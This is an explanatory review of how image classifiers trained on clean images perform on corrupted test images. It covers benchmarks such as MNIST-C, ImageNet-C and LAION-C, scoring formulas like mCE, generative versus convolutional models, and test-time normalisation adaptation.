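# Recognising corrupted images without retraining: generative hierarchical models and discriminative convolutional networks

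## What it means to test on corrupted images without retraining

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match the given ones. They then measure its accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. In corruption testing, the tester damages the new pictures with noise, blur, clutter or missing regions, mildly enough that a person can still name the object, and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

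Handwritten digits are the simplest case. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) trained a small neural network on clean scans of digits, and it labelled 99.22% of new clean scans correctly. When they drew a randomly oriented zigzag across each of those test digits, the same network's accuracy fell to 91.79%. Errors rose from about 8 per thousand digits to about 82, though a human reader would mostly ignore the zigzag. Accuracy was much higher with dotted lines (98.09%), so a line across the digit does not always cause a large drop. Much of the research on this problem examines whether training a model to generate digits, as well as tell them apart, would protect it against a zigzag that was absent from its training data.

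### The two datasets

Mu and Gilmer's digits come from MNIST, a set of small grey images that has been a benchmark since the 1990s. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces how its makers built it. The US standards institute, NIST, had released training digits written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high-school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two sources so that the training and test digits would resemble each other, and put 250 of the students in each set so that no student's handwriting appears in both. They shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box and placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28×28 image. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

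A corruption test deliberately breaks the resemblance between training and test images, and Yadav and Bottou's measurements give a sense of how much accuracy depends on it. They trained a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and got an error of 0.82% on the official MNIST test digits. On 50,000 further digits from the same pool, which MNIST's makers had never distributed, the error was 1.08%. The fresh sample of ordinary digits therefore raised the error by about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas Mu and Gilmer's zigzags raised their network's error by more than seven points. Yadav and Bottou also found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, and that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set, even though the mismatch is so small.

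ImageNet is the corresponding benchmark for photographs. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. Researchers mostly use the smaller set from its annual competition. Since 2012, that set has had 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the named object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

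ImageNet's creators also encouraged workers to accept photographs regardless of occlusion and clutter. "Clean" ImageNet images therefore include partly hidden objects and crowded scenes, and "clean" means only that nobody corrupted the photographs afterwards. Training on ImageNet exposes a network to some occlusion, while training on MNIST exposes it to almost none, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from digits to photographs.

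### Convolution, pooling and learned features

The network in the zigzag example is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. Its basic operation, described in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016), is to slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3×3 kernel might have −1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and 1s in the right. The sum is 0 over a blank patch and 3 over a patch with ink (value 1) only in the right-hand column. The kernel therefore marks places where ink begins on the right. The grid of all its sums is called a feature map.

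A 3×3 kernel fits into a 28×28 image at 26×26 positions, because 28 − 3 + 1 = 26. The network uses the same nine weights at all 676 positions. A layer with a separate weight for each pair of pixel and output would need 529,984 weights.

Pooling then shrinks the feature map. Max pooling moves a window across the map and keeps only the largest value at each position. A 2×2 window moving two steps at a time reduces the 26×26 map to 13×13, a quarter of the values. If the edge shifts by a pixel within its window, the output stays the same, so pooling gives the network some tolerance to small displacements.

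A feature is the pattern to which a kernel responds. In older recognition systems, a designer chose the features by hand. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) complained that accuracy then depended largely on the designer's skill, and that the features had to be redesigned for each new problem. They learned the features from data instead. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the correct label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the average loss over the training set. The network ends up with whatever kernels reduced the loss on the training images, without anyone specifying an edge detector, for example. If those images contain no zigzags, nothing in the procedure favours kernels that cope with them.

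"Hierarchical" refers to the stacking of such layers. Kernels in the second layer run over the feature maps of the first, so they can respond to arrangements of edges, such as a corner, and kernels in later layers can respond to arrangements of those arrangements. The word has a stricter meaning in the hierarchical compositional network (HCN), the generative model of binary images that Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues (2016) presented in *Hierarchical Compositional Feature Learning*. In the HCN, a feature is a list of features from the layer below and their relative positions, and pooling lets each listed feature shift slightly from its position.

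### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Write x for an image and y for a label. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, directly. The CNNs so far are of this kind. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable this particular image would be if it belonged to class y, and gets from there to a label by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

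Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of class y before seeing the image, and the sum runs over all classes y′. If there are two classes with equal priors of 0.5, and p(x|A) = 0.02 and p(x|B) = 0.005, then the probability of A given the image is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If B were four times as common as A, the priors would be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Both products would then be 0.004, and the two classes would be equally probable.

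The absolute size of the likelihoods does not affect the result. Suppose a scratch on the image makes it a hundred times less probable under both classes, reducing the likelihoods to 0.0002 and 0.00005. The probability of A is still 0.8. But if the scratch divides the likelihood under A by 100 and the likelihood under B by only 10, the probability of A falls to about 0.29 and the label changes. A generative classifier can therefore assign an image a very low likelihood under every class and still label it correctly, provided that the damage reduces all the likelihoods by about the same factor.

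The two approaches also differ in what training rewards. A generative model seeks weights that make the images and labels jointly probable, and the joint probability splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Discriminative training keeps the first term and drops the second. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that this discards all the information about how images are structured, so the model needs more examples to reach the same performance and is less invariant to new test data. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, because it describes a tendency and even a good model of clean digits holds no information about zigzags themselves. Its strength depends on whether knowing what a whole digit looks like helps separate the digit from something drawn over it.

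### Corruption robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave this kind of test a formal definition. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution from which its clean images and labels come, and C a set of corruptions, each a function c that turns an image x into a damaged image c(x). The corruption robustness of f is its expected accuracy when both the image and the corruption are random draws. For a finite set C that is a weighted average:

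robustness(f) = Σ P(c) · P( f(c(x)) = y )

The sum runs over the corruptions in C, P(c) approximates how often each one occurs in the real world, and the second factor is the accuracy of f on images with that corruption. Adversarial robustness instead measures worst-case accuracy, when an opponent who knows the classifier adds the most harmful change δ within a small size limit. Corruptions don't depend on the classifier, and the sum averages accuracy over them, so a severe error on one image counts no more than any other error.

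The weights P(c) can change a model's score substantially. Mu and Gilmer's network scores 94.94% when dotted lines and zigzags are equally common, but it would score 97.46% if nine in ten damaged digits had dotted lines. Nobody knows the true frequencies for most uses, so the standard suites of corruptions generally weight each type equally. A ranking of two models on such a suite may therefore not hold for a particular camera or scanner.

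### What counts as retraining

"Without retraining" means that the model's weights stay fixed after training on clean images. The strict version allows no corrupted images in training. *RECAP* (2026), for example, uses only clean MNIST digits to train every model it compares. Several common practices relax this requirement to different degrees.

Fine-tuning on the corruption is retraining, because it continues training the finished network on corrupted images. When Mu and Gilmer did this with zigzags, accuracy on digits with zigzags rose from 91.79% to 99.05%, almost the accuracy on clean images. The network was evidently capable of this accuracy, but training on clean images had not produced it.

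Data augmentation is harder to classify, because the engineer alters the training images from the start, for instance by cropping or mirroring them, but freezes the weights before the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit standard augmentation and even training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. They discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask anyone who does it to declare it. They concede that the distinction between permitted and discouraged training is blurred, since cropping an image also shifts it.

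Mu and Gilmer's second experiment supports defining "without retraining" by whether the network has trained on the corruption it is tested on. They fine-tuned their network on 30 of 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. This training did not produce general robustness. Averaged over all choices of the held-out corruption, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%. The results varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy on held-out zigzags rose to 96.13%, perhaps because the training corruptions included other kinds of line. Accuracy on a held-out stripe, which inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle of the image, fell from 91.47% to 75.36%.

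Another practice keeps the kernels fixed but recomputes normalisation statistics at test time. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average from the intermediate values and divide by their spread, using statistics saved from the training images. Fog shifts the intermediate values, so the saved statistics no longer fit. Replacing them with statistics from a batch of foggy test images partly cancels the shift. This is strictly not retraining, because no learned weight changes. But it gives the network information about the corruption that a fully frozen network doesn't get, so a fair comparison has to report the two separately.

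Some generative models do a lot of computing on each test image, which raises the question of whether this counts as retraining. The HCN has weights, which are shared across all images, and latent variables, which it infers separately for each image. The latent variables are unobserved quantities, such as which part is where. Inferring them does not count as retraining, because the weights stay fixed and the HCN does the same for clean and corrupted images.

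### Grounds for hope and for doubt

A generative model describes how an image is produced, which can include how it is corrupted. In the HCN, parts combine into a clean binary image, and a noisy channel then flips individual pixels with small fixed probabilities. The model can therefore treat a stray pixel as noise rather than as part of the digit. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that, when the HCN classifies in a single pass from image to label, changing the flip probabilities rescales the scores but leaves the highest-scoring class the same. They conclude that one can train the model on clean images, where the parts are easier to learn, and use it on noisy ones. The result covers pixels that flip independently, but the pixels of a zigzag all turn on together, which the noisy channel does not model.

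A generative classifier may cope badly with corruption because it has to assign a probability to the entire image, all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, including those with no bearing on the label. Suppose it treats the pixels as independent within each class, and a line adds 20 pixels of ink, each half as probable under the right class as under a wrong one. Together, those pixels favour the wrong class by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, which would outweigh almost any evidence from the digit itself. A discriminative model can learn to give irrelevant pixels little weight, though training on clean images does not guarantee that it will.

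Mu and Gilmer also tested analysis by synthesis (ABS), a generative classifier with a separate network for each digit. ABS was more accurate than the discriminative CNN on zigzags (96.19% against 91.79%), but less accurate on average over all 15 corruptions in their benchmark (82.46% against 91.21%). On the inverted stripe, its accuracy was 24.39%, compared with 91.47% for the CNN.

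## How corruption test sets are built and scored

The maker of a corruption test chooses which kinds of corruption to include, how strong to make them, and what formula to use to turn error rates into a score. These choices can determine which of two models looks more robust.

### Choosing the damage

The test that accompanied the HCN in 2016 is small and poorly documented. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues applied six corruptions to MNIST digits, which they call noise, border, patches, grid, line clutter and deletion. They show a picture of each but don't give the settings, such as the share of flipped pixels or the thickness of the lines, so another team could not rebuild the test exactly from the paper. The missing settings matter because the HCN's error ranged from about 15% on patches to 69% on the grid, and a sparser grid might have been much easier. They also report only one error rate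 per corruption, so the test cannot show whether a model fails gradually or all at once as the damage increases.

It is also unclear which digits they corrupted. The text refers to corrupted versions of the MNIST training set, but the results table gives "test error". The choice of digits probably has little effect on the results, since both models learned from only 400 digits, less than 1% of the training set.

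Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a fixed public suite, partly so that researchers could not pick whichever corruptions suited their own model. It has 15 types in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from light arriving in discrete particles) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
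- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions.

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, or 3.75 million images. The mildest versions are barely noticeable, and the strongest can nearly destroy the picture. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Because the images are saved as JPEGs, they all have light compression on top of their named corruption.

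Tuning a model on the 15 test types would make it look more robust than it is, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra type per family for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on a lens) and saturation. These are fairly similar to the test types. Speckle noise, like shot noise, is stronger where the image is brighter, so tuning on speckle noise partly prepares a model for shot noise.

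MNIST-C adapts the idea to MNIST. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from the literature and kept 15. Seven are modified from ImageNet-C: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Four more shear, scale, rotate or shift the digit. The last four are stripe, dotted line, zigzag and "Canny edges", which replaces the digit with the outlines found by an edge detector.

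They selected these 15 by four criteria:

- **Non-triviality.** A corruption had to lower the accuracy of various models, and Mu and Gilmer tuned its severity until it exposed weaknesses in CNNs.
- **Preserved meaning.** A person still had to see the same digit. Mu and Gilmer checked this by looking at the images themselves and did not run an experiment with other readers.
- **Realism.** The damage had to be something that a camera, the surroundings or a physical mark could plausibly cause. They applied this loosely, counting Canny edges as a physical modification.
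- **Breadth.** They trained CNNs on various combinations of the 31 corruptions and avoided keeping groups on which the networks' accuracy was very similar.

The first criterion makes the test set partly dependent on the classifier. No single corruption is aimed at a particular network, but Mu and Gilmer chose the corruptions and their severities by watching CNNs fail. Any bias this introduces into a comparison with other models should work against the CNNs. The plain CNN still had the highest average accuracy of the six models they tested, and the likely direction of the bias makes that result harder to dismiss.

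The 2026 paper *RECAP* uses the name MNIST-C for a different suite, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to MNIST at five severities. It does not cite the 2019 suite. Scores on the two are not comparable because the corruption types and severities differ. The suites share only six types: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness. The 2019 suite has one tuned severity per type and includes shifted digits and zigzags, while the 2026 suite has snow and JPEG compression instead.

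### Corruption error and its relative version

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of a baseline model. Write E_f(c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, and E_b(c, s) for the baseline's. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E_f(c, s) / Σₛ E_b(c, s)

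where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

mCE(f) = (1/15) Σ_c CE(f, c)

Papers usually give both as percentages. The baseline for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, an early CNN, which scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

The choice of baseline can change how models rank by mCE, though any baseline gives a usable scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that even one that gets every image wrong will do, in which case mCE is simply the average error. Suppose the baseline's error is 80% on fog and 40% on brightness. A model that cuts its error by ten percentage points then improves its corruption error by 12.5 points if the gain is on fog and by 25 if it is on brightness. The baseline's error rates therefore weight the corruptions, as the frequencies P(c) do in the definition of corruption robustness, but they depend on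 how well one old network handled each corruption, not on how often it occurs.

A model can also have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error measures the decline instead:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E_f(c, s) − E_f(clean)] / Σₛ [E_b(c, s) − E_b(clean)]

Its average over the corruption types is the relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich print this formula without the inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error once from the whole sum. *RECAP* includes the brackets, which show that the clean error is subtracted at every severity.

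Mu and Gilmer use the relative version, with their plain CNN as the baseline. MNIST-C has one severity per corruption type, so each sum has a single term, and the ratio is the accuracy the tested model loses divided by the accuracy the baseline loses. Their comparison includes an adversarially trained CNN, which learned from images with small worst-case changes. The table shows five of the 15 corruptions, with ratios calculated from Mu and Gilmer's accuracy figures.

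| Corruption | Points lost by plain CNN | Points lost by adversarially trained CNN | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Brightness | 1.90 | 53.76 | 28.3 |
| Impulse noise | 4.02 | 40.93 | 10.2 |
| Canny edges | 32.05 | 18.64 | 0.58 |
| Shifted digit | 42.89 | 44.65 | 1.04 |
| Sum over all 15 | 128.13 | 293.42 | 2.29 |

Over the whole suite, the adversarially trained network loses 2.29 times as much accuracy to corruption as the plain network. Its relative mCE is much higher, at 449%, because that score averages a ratio for each corruption, and the ratio has a tiny denominator when a corruption barely affects the plain network. Brightness alone contributes 42% of the total, and without it the score would be 279%.

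A ratio above 1 can also raise the mean far more than a ratio below 1 can lower it. If a model lost no accuracy on shot noise, its ratio would fall from 1 to 0 and lower the mean by less than 7 percentage points, while the brightness ratio of 28.3 raises it by about 182.

That ratio reflects a real weakness, since the network labels only 44.64% of brightened digits correctly. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found a likely reason. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and this network resists small changes by treating everything above roughly mid-grey as white. Brightening the image can push the background over that threshold. This failure matters a great deal to a user who expects brighter scans, but one who expects an even mix of the 15 corruptions would get a better estimate from the summed losses.

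The small denominator can change a ranking. Mu and Gilmer tested another CNN, which was trained against harmful changes generated by a second neural network. Its mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions is higher than that of the network in the table (79.95% against 78.84%), but its relative mCE is worse (497% against 449%). Without brightness, its relative mCE would be slightly better (277% against 279%).

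Mean accuracy avoids the problem of small denominators, but Mu and Gilmer's published means need correcting. They report that the plain CNN's accuracy averages 91.21% over the benchmark, but the 15 corruption accuracies in their table average 90.68%. The average reaches 91.21% only if the 99.22% accuracy on clean digits is included as a sixteenth entry. The same is true of every model in the table.

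| Model | Printed mean (%) | Mean over the 15 corruptions (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CNN | 91.21 | 90.68 | 100 |
| ABS | 82.46 | 81.36 | 234 |
| Second CNN, trained against generated changes | 81.14 | 79.95 | 497 |
| First adversarially trained CNN | 80.06 | 78.84 | 449 |
| Second CNN, trained like the first | 78.86 | 77.55 | 579 |
| Capsule network | 77.60 | 76.14 | 531 |

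The models' ranking by accuracy stays the same. The correction is larger for the weaker models because the gap between their clean and corrupted accuracy is wider, so the plain CNN's lead over ABS grows from 8.75 to 9.32 points. The relative mCE doesn't need this correction because it averages over only the 15 corruptions.

A plain mean is also biased towards the corruptions that do the most damage. Shifted digits and Canny edges account for 58% of the accuracy the plain CNN loses. Mu and Gilmer publish the accuracy for each corruption, so readers can apply their own weights.

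The relative score has another flaw, which matters for unusual models: a model with high clean error has little room to get worse. A program that guesses one of the ten digits at random has an error of about 90% on both clean and corrupted digits, so its relative mCE is about zero, far better than that of any useful classifier.

*RECAP* contains a milder case, in which its own model has the lowest relative mCE in the comparison (34.1%) but the highest clean error (11.7%). A simple fully connected network has a relative mCE of 52.1% and a clean error of 1.9%. On shot noise, their relative corruption errors are 5% and 10%, so the *RECAP* model looks twice as robust. But AlexNet, the baseline, has a clean error of 2.1%, so its error can rise by at most 97.9 points. The difference between the two models' increases in error is therefore less than 6 points, even allowing for rounding. Because the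 *RECAP* model's clean error is 9.8 points higher, the simple network must have mislabelled fewer of the noisy digits.

The paper reports this trade-off. It also gives two negative relative scores for JPEG compression, meaning that two of its models made slightly fewer errors on compressed digits than on clean ones. The suggested explanation is that compression smooths away fine variation that had been interfering with recognition.

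Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use the term *specification overfitting*, in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, for the more general danger that a system improves on a metric for some extra property, such as robustness, at the expense of its main task or other requirements. Of the 74 papers they surveyed, 62 tried to improve such a metric, while 48 examined the effect on other metrics. For a corruption test, the obvious precaution is to report clean error alongside the relative score.

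### Training images that resemble the test

Leaving the test corruptions out of training does not guarantee that they are unfamiliar to the model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained several networks, each on images altered in a different way but never blurred, and tested them all on motion blur. The networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, still did much better than one trained on clean images, while training on colour changes gave no benefit. The training procedure superimposed altered copies of each image, and superimposing slightly shifted copies produces something much like a blurred picture.

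To measure this resemblance, they took a trained network and recorded how an alteration changes the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. Write f(t) for the average change that alteration t produces. If A is a sample of the alterations used in training and c a test corruption, the distance between them is

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − mean f(c) ‖

where the mean runs over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training alteration, and a separate experiment shows why. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero. A few similar training images are enough, so the average distance is a poor guide.

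They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common image alterations, five geometric and four colour. The closer the training alterations were to the corruption, the lower the error tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10's version of ImageNet-C. Brightness was an exception, possibly because a single average describes it badly. Published augmentation methods followed the same trend. One of them, Patch Gaussian, adds noise to square patches of the training images, and its distance to the noise corruptions is small.

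A correlation over subsets of nine alterations is limited evidence on its own, but the experiments with shifts and mixtures vary the training images directly and support the same conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions is therefore too weak, because an engineer can follow it and still train on near copies of them, perhaps without noticing.

In response, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar") and a CIFAR-10 counterpart, choosing new corruptions that were far from the original ones by the same kind of measurement. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new test sets than on the old ones. Some still beat the baseline, so part of their benefit carried over to unfamiliar corruptions.

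This criticism barely applies to experiments in which every model trains on unaltered digits, as in *RECAP*. It matters more for photographs, where CNNs often train with heavy augmentation. A comparison between such a network and a generative classifier on ImageNet-C is hard to interpret without knowing what each was trained on.

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Many recent vision models are trained on huge collections of web images, which may include corrupted ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web collection LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A web-trained model may therefore have been trained on images with all 15 corruptions, even if its weights are frozen during the test.

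They responded with six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a piece of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts random rectangles sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
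- **Stickers** pastes on small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** alternately lightens and darkens the cells of a 14×14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. They grouped 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. With 273 photographs per class, the suite has 131,040 images, and random guessing would get 6.25% of them right. Like ImageNet-C's makers, they ask others not to train models on the suite.

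To check that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, Li and colleagues compared image statistics using features from a trained network. The distance from LAION's pictures was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also much less accurate on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a distortion could also lower accuracy by destroying the information needed to name the object. To test this possibility, they fine-tuned a large model on over 336,000 photographs with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the images evidently retain enough information to identify the class, though accuracy on the Stickers distortion reached only 67.4%.

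The human scores come from 19 students, who each classified 600 images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table compares their scores with those of EVA-G, the model with the highest average accuracy, and ResNet-50, a CNN trained only on ImageNet. All scores are averages over the five levels.

| Distortion | Mildest to strongest level | EVA-G (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | Average person (%) | Best person (%) |
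| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | tile size 4 to 28 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 224 to 60 columns | 53.6 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 4 to 20 shifted regions | 70.8 | 20.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Geometric Shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 patches | 53.4 | 7.0 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightness changed by 50 to 150–255 | 97.2 | 23.4 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
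| Average | | 67.5 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept text and images, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the photographs, also above the average person's score.

The overall lead comes mostly from the three distortions at the bottom of the table. On Mosaic and Glitched, the best person did better than every model whose scores Li and colleagues list. The best-person figure of 55.2% averages the top participant's score on each distortion. It is not one person's score, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions.

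It is also doubtful that the models recognised the objects themselves in the hardest images. At the strongest level, Geometric Shapes hides 93% of the object and Stickers hides 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the visible background, such as water around a boat. People and models also tended to fail on different images.

Despite these doubts, LAION-C separates models that ImageNet-C does not. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two suites (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two suites rank about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders.

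LAION-C's extra difficulty changes what it tests. A corruption is supposed to leave the label clear to a person, but the average person was wrong more than half the time on LAION-C. A model that fails on one of Mu and Gilmer's zigzags has usually missed something obvious to a human reader, but a failure on LAION-C's strongest levels often shows only that the model, like most people, could not make out a nearly hidden object.

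## Why convolutional networks trained on clean images fail on corrupted ones

Convolutional networks became much more accurate on clean photographs during the 2010s. Their accuracy on corrupted photographs rose by about the same number of points, so the gap remained. Hendrycks and Dietterich documented this in 2019 by taking a series of CNNs trained on clean ImageNet images and testing them on ImageNet-C.

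| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but its relative score is slightly worse. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that, averaged over ImageNet-C, AlexNet labels 21.1% of the photographs correctly and ResNet-50 labels 39.2%. Compared with clean images, corruption adds 35.4 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 36.9 to ResNet-50's.

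Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which is true if it is measured by the percentage points of accuracy lost on corrupted images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, AlexNet keeps 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 52%, a clear improvement.

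The DenseNets and ResNeXts did better on both measures. These networks combine more feature maps at each stage, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call feature aggregation. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy alone does not explain its advantage. Larger versions of both designs did better still. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute these gains to redundancy and capacity, though they did not test that explanation separately.

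### What a digit network gets wrong

MNIST-C is a simpler dataset in which to look for causes. Mu and Gilmer's plain CNN scores 99.22% on clean digits. Its accuracy stays above 97% with shot noise, dotted lines, spatter, shearing and extra brightness, and is between 91% and 97% on eight other corruptions. It drops to 67.17% on Canny edges and 56.33% on shifted digits.

Accuracy tends to fall more when a corruption breaks a regularity that all the training digits shared. The number of altered pixels does not predict the loss. Shot noise speckles the image but lowers accuracy by about one point, while a shift leaves every stroke intact and lowers it by 43. MNIST's makers centred every digit, so training did not penalise weights that work only for centred digits. Convolution can handle a shift, because moving the digit moves the feature map. But small CNNs typically end in layers with a separate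 weight for each position in the final map, and pooling absorbs only small displacements. Canny edges break a different regularity by turning each solid stroke into an outline. Shearing the digits lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, and handwriting already slants naturally.

This is an inference from one network's scores, but it fits a general explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The paper suggests that models lack robustness because they can do well in training without it. Its example is a modified version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel indicates the label. A network can do well by using that pixel, but it fails when the pixel is removed. Ordinary photographs also contain many cues of this kind, though they are less obvious.

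### Following noise through a layer

Noise that averages to zero can still mislead a network. For example, the earlier 3×3 edge kernel, with its columns of −1s, 0s and 1s, gives 0 on a blank patch and 3 on a full edge. Suppose each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where ink is 1.

Six of the filter's nine weights are 1 or −1, so the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. Its average is still 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel. For the same reason, a uniform increase in brightness doesn't change the output, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum value.

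**Normalisation.** Suppose the kernel's outputs on clean images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network has saved these figures. Noise raises the standard deviation to √(0.5² + 0.49²), or 0.70. Dividing by the saved 0.5 then gives values with a standard deviation of 1.4, but the later layers were trained on values with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by 0.70 would restore the overall scale, but it would also reduce the full edge's normalised output from 6 to about 4.3, and the blank patch would still be noisy.

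With the saved statistics, noise on a blank patch has a standard deviation of 0.98. Max pooling keeps the largest of four such values, which averages about 0.84 after allowing for the pixels that neighbouring positions share, compared with 0 on a clean blank patch. Max pooling therefore turns symmetrical noise into a spurious positive signal, whereas averaging the four values would have kept the mean at 0.

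The next layer can magnify this bias. A kernel that adds up nine pooled values from a blank region would produce about 7.6 instead of 0, which is more than the 6 that a full edge gives on a clean image. The random fluctuations partly cancel when added, but the bias adds up in full. Real kernels mix positive and negative weights, so the effect is usually weaker.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured the shift in a real ResNet-50 by comparing the means and spreads at its normalisation layers on clean and corrupted photographs. The largest differences were in early and late layers that shrink the feature map. They did not measure the effect of max pooling by itself, so the calculation above illustrates a possible mechanism but does not explain their result.

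### Recomputing the statistics

If outdated statistics cause errors, replacing them should recover some accuracy without changing any weights. Schneider and colleagues estimated new ones from unlabelled test images with the same corruption, and blended them with the saved ones:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_train + n/(N+n) · μ_test

Here n is the number of test images and N sets how much weight the saved mean receives. The same weighting applies to the variance. A large N protects against poor estimates when n is small.

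On ImageNet-C, this lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4% with one image, 65.0% with eight, and 62.2% with all 50,000. Most of the 25 architectures tested improved by around ten points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, used the same approach to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, and report that a few images, such as 32, are enough.

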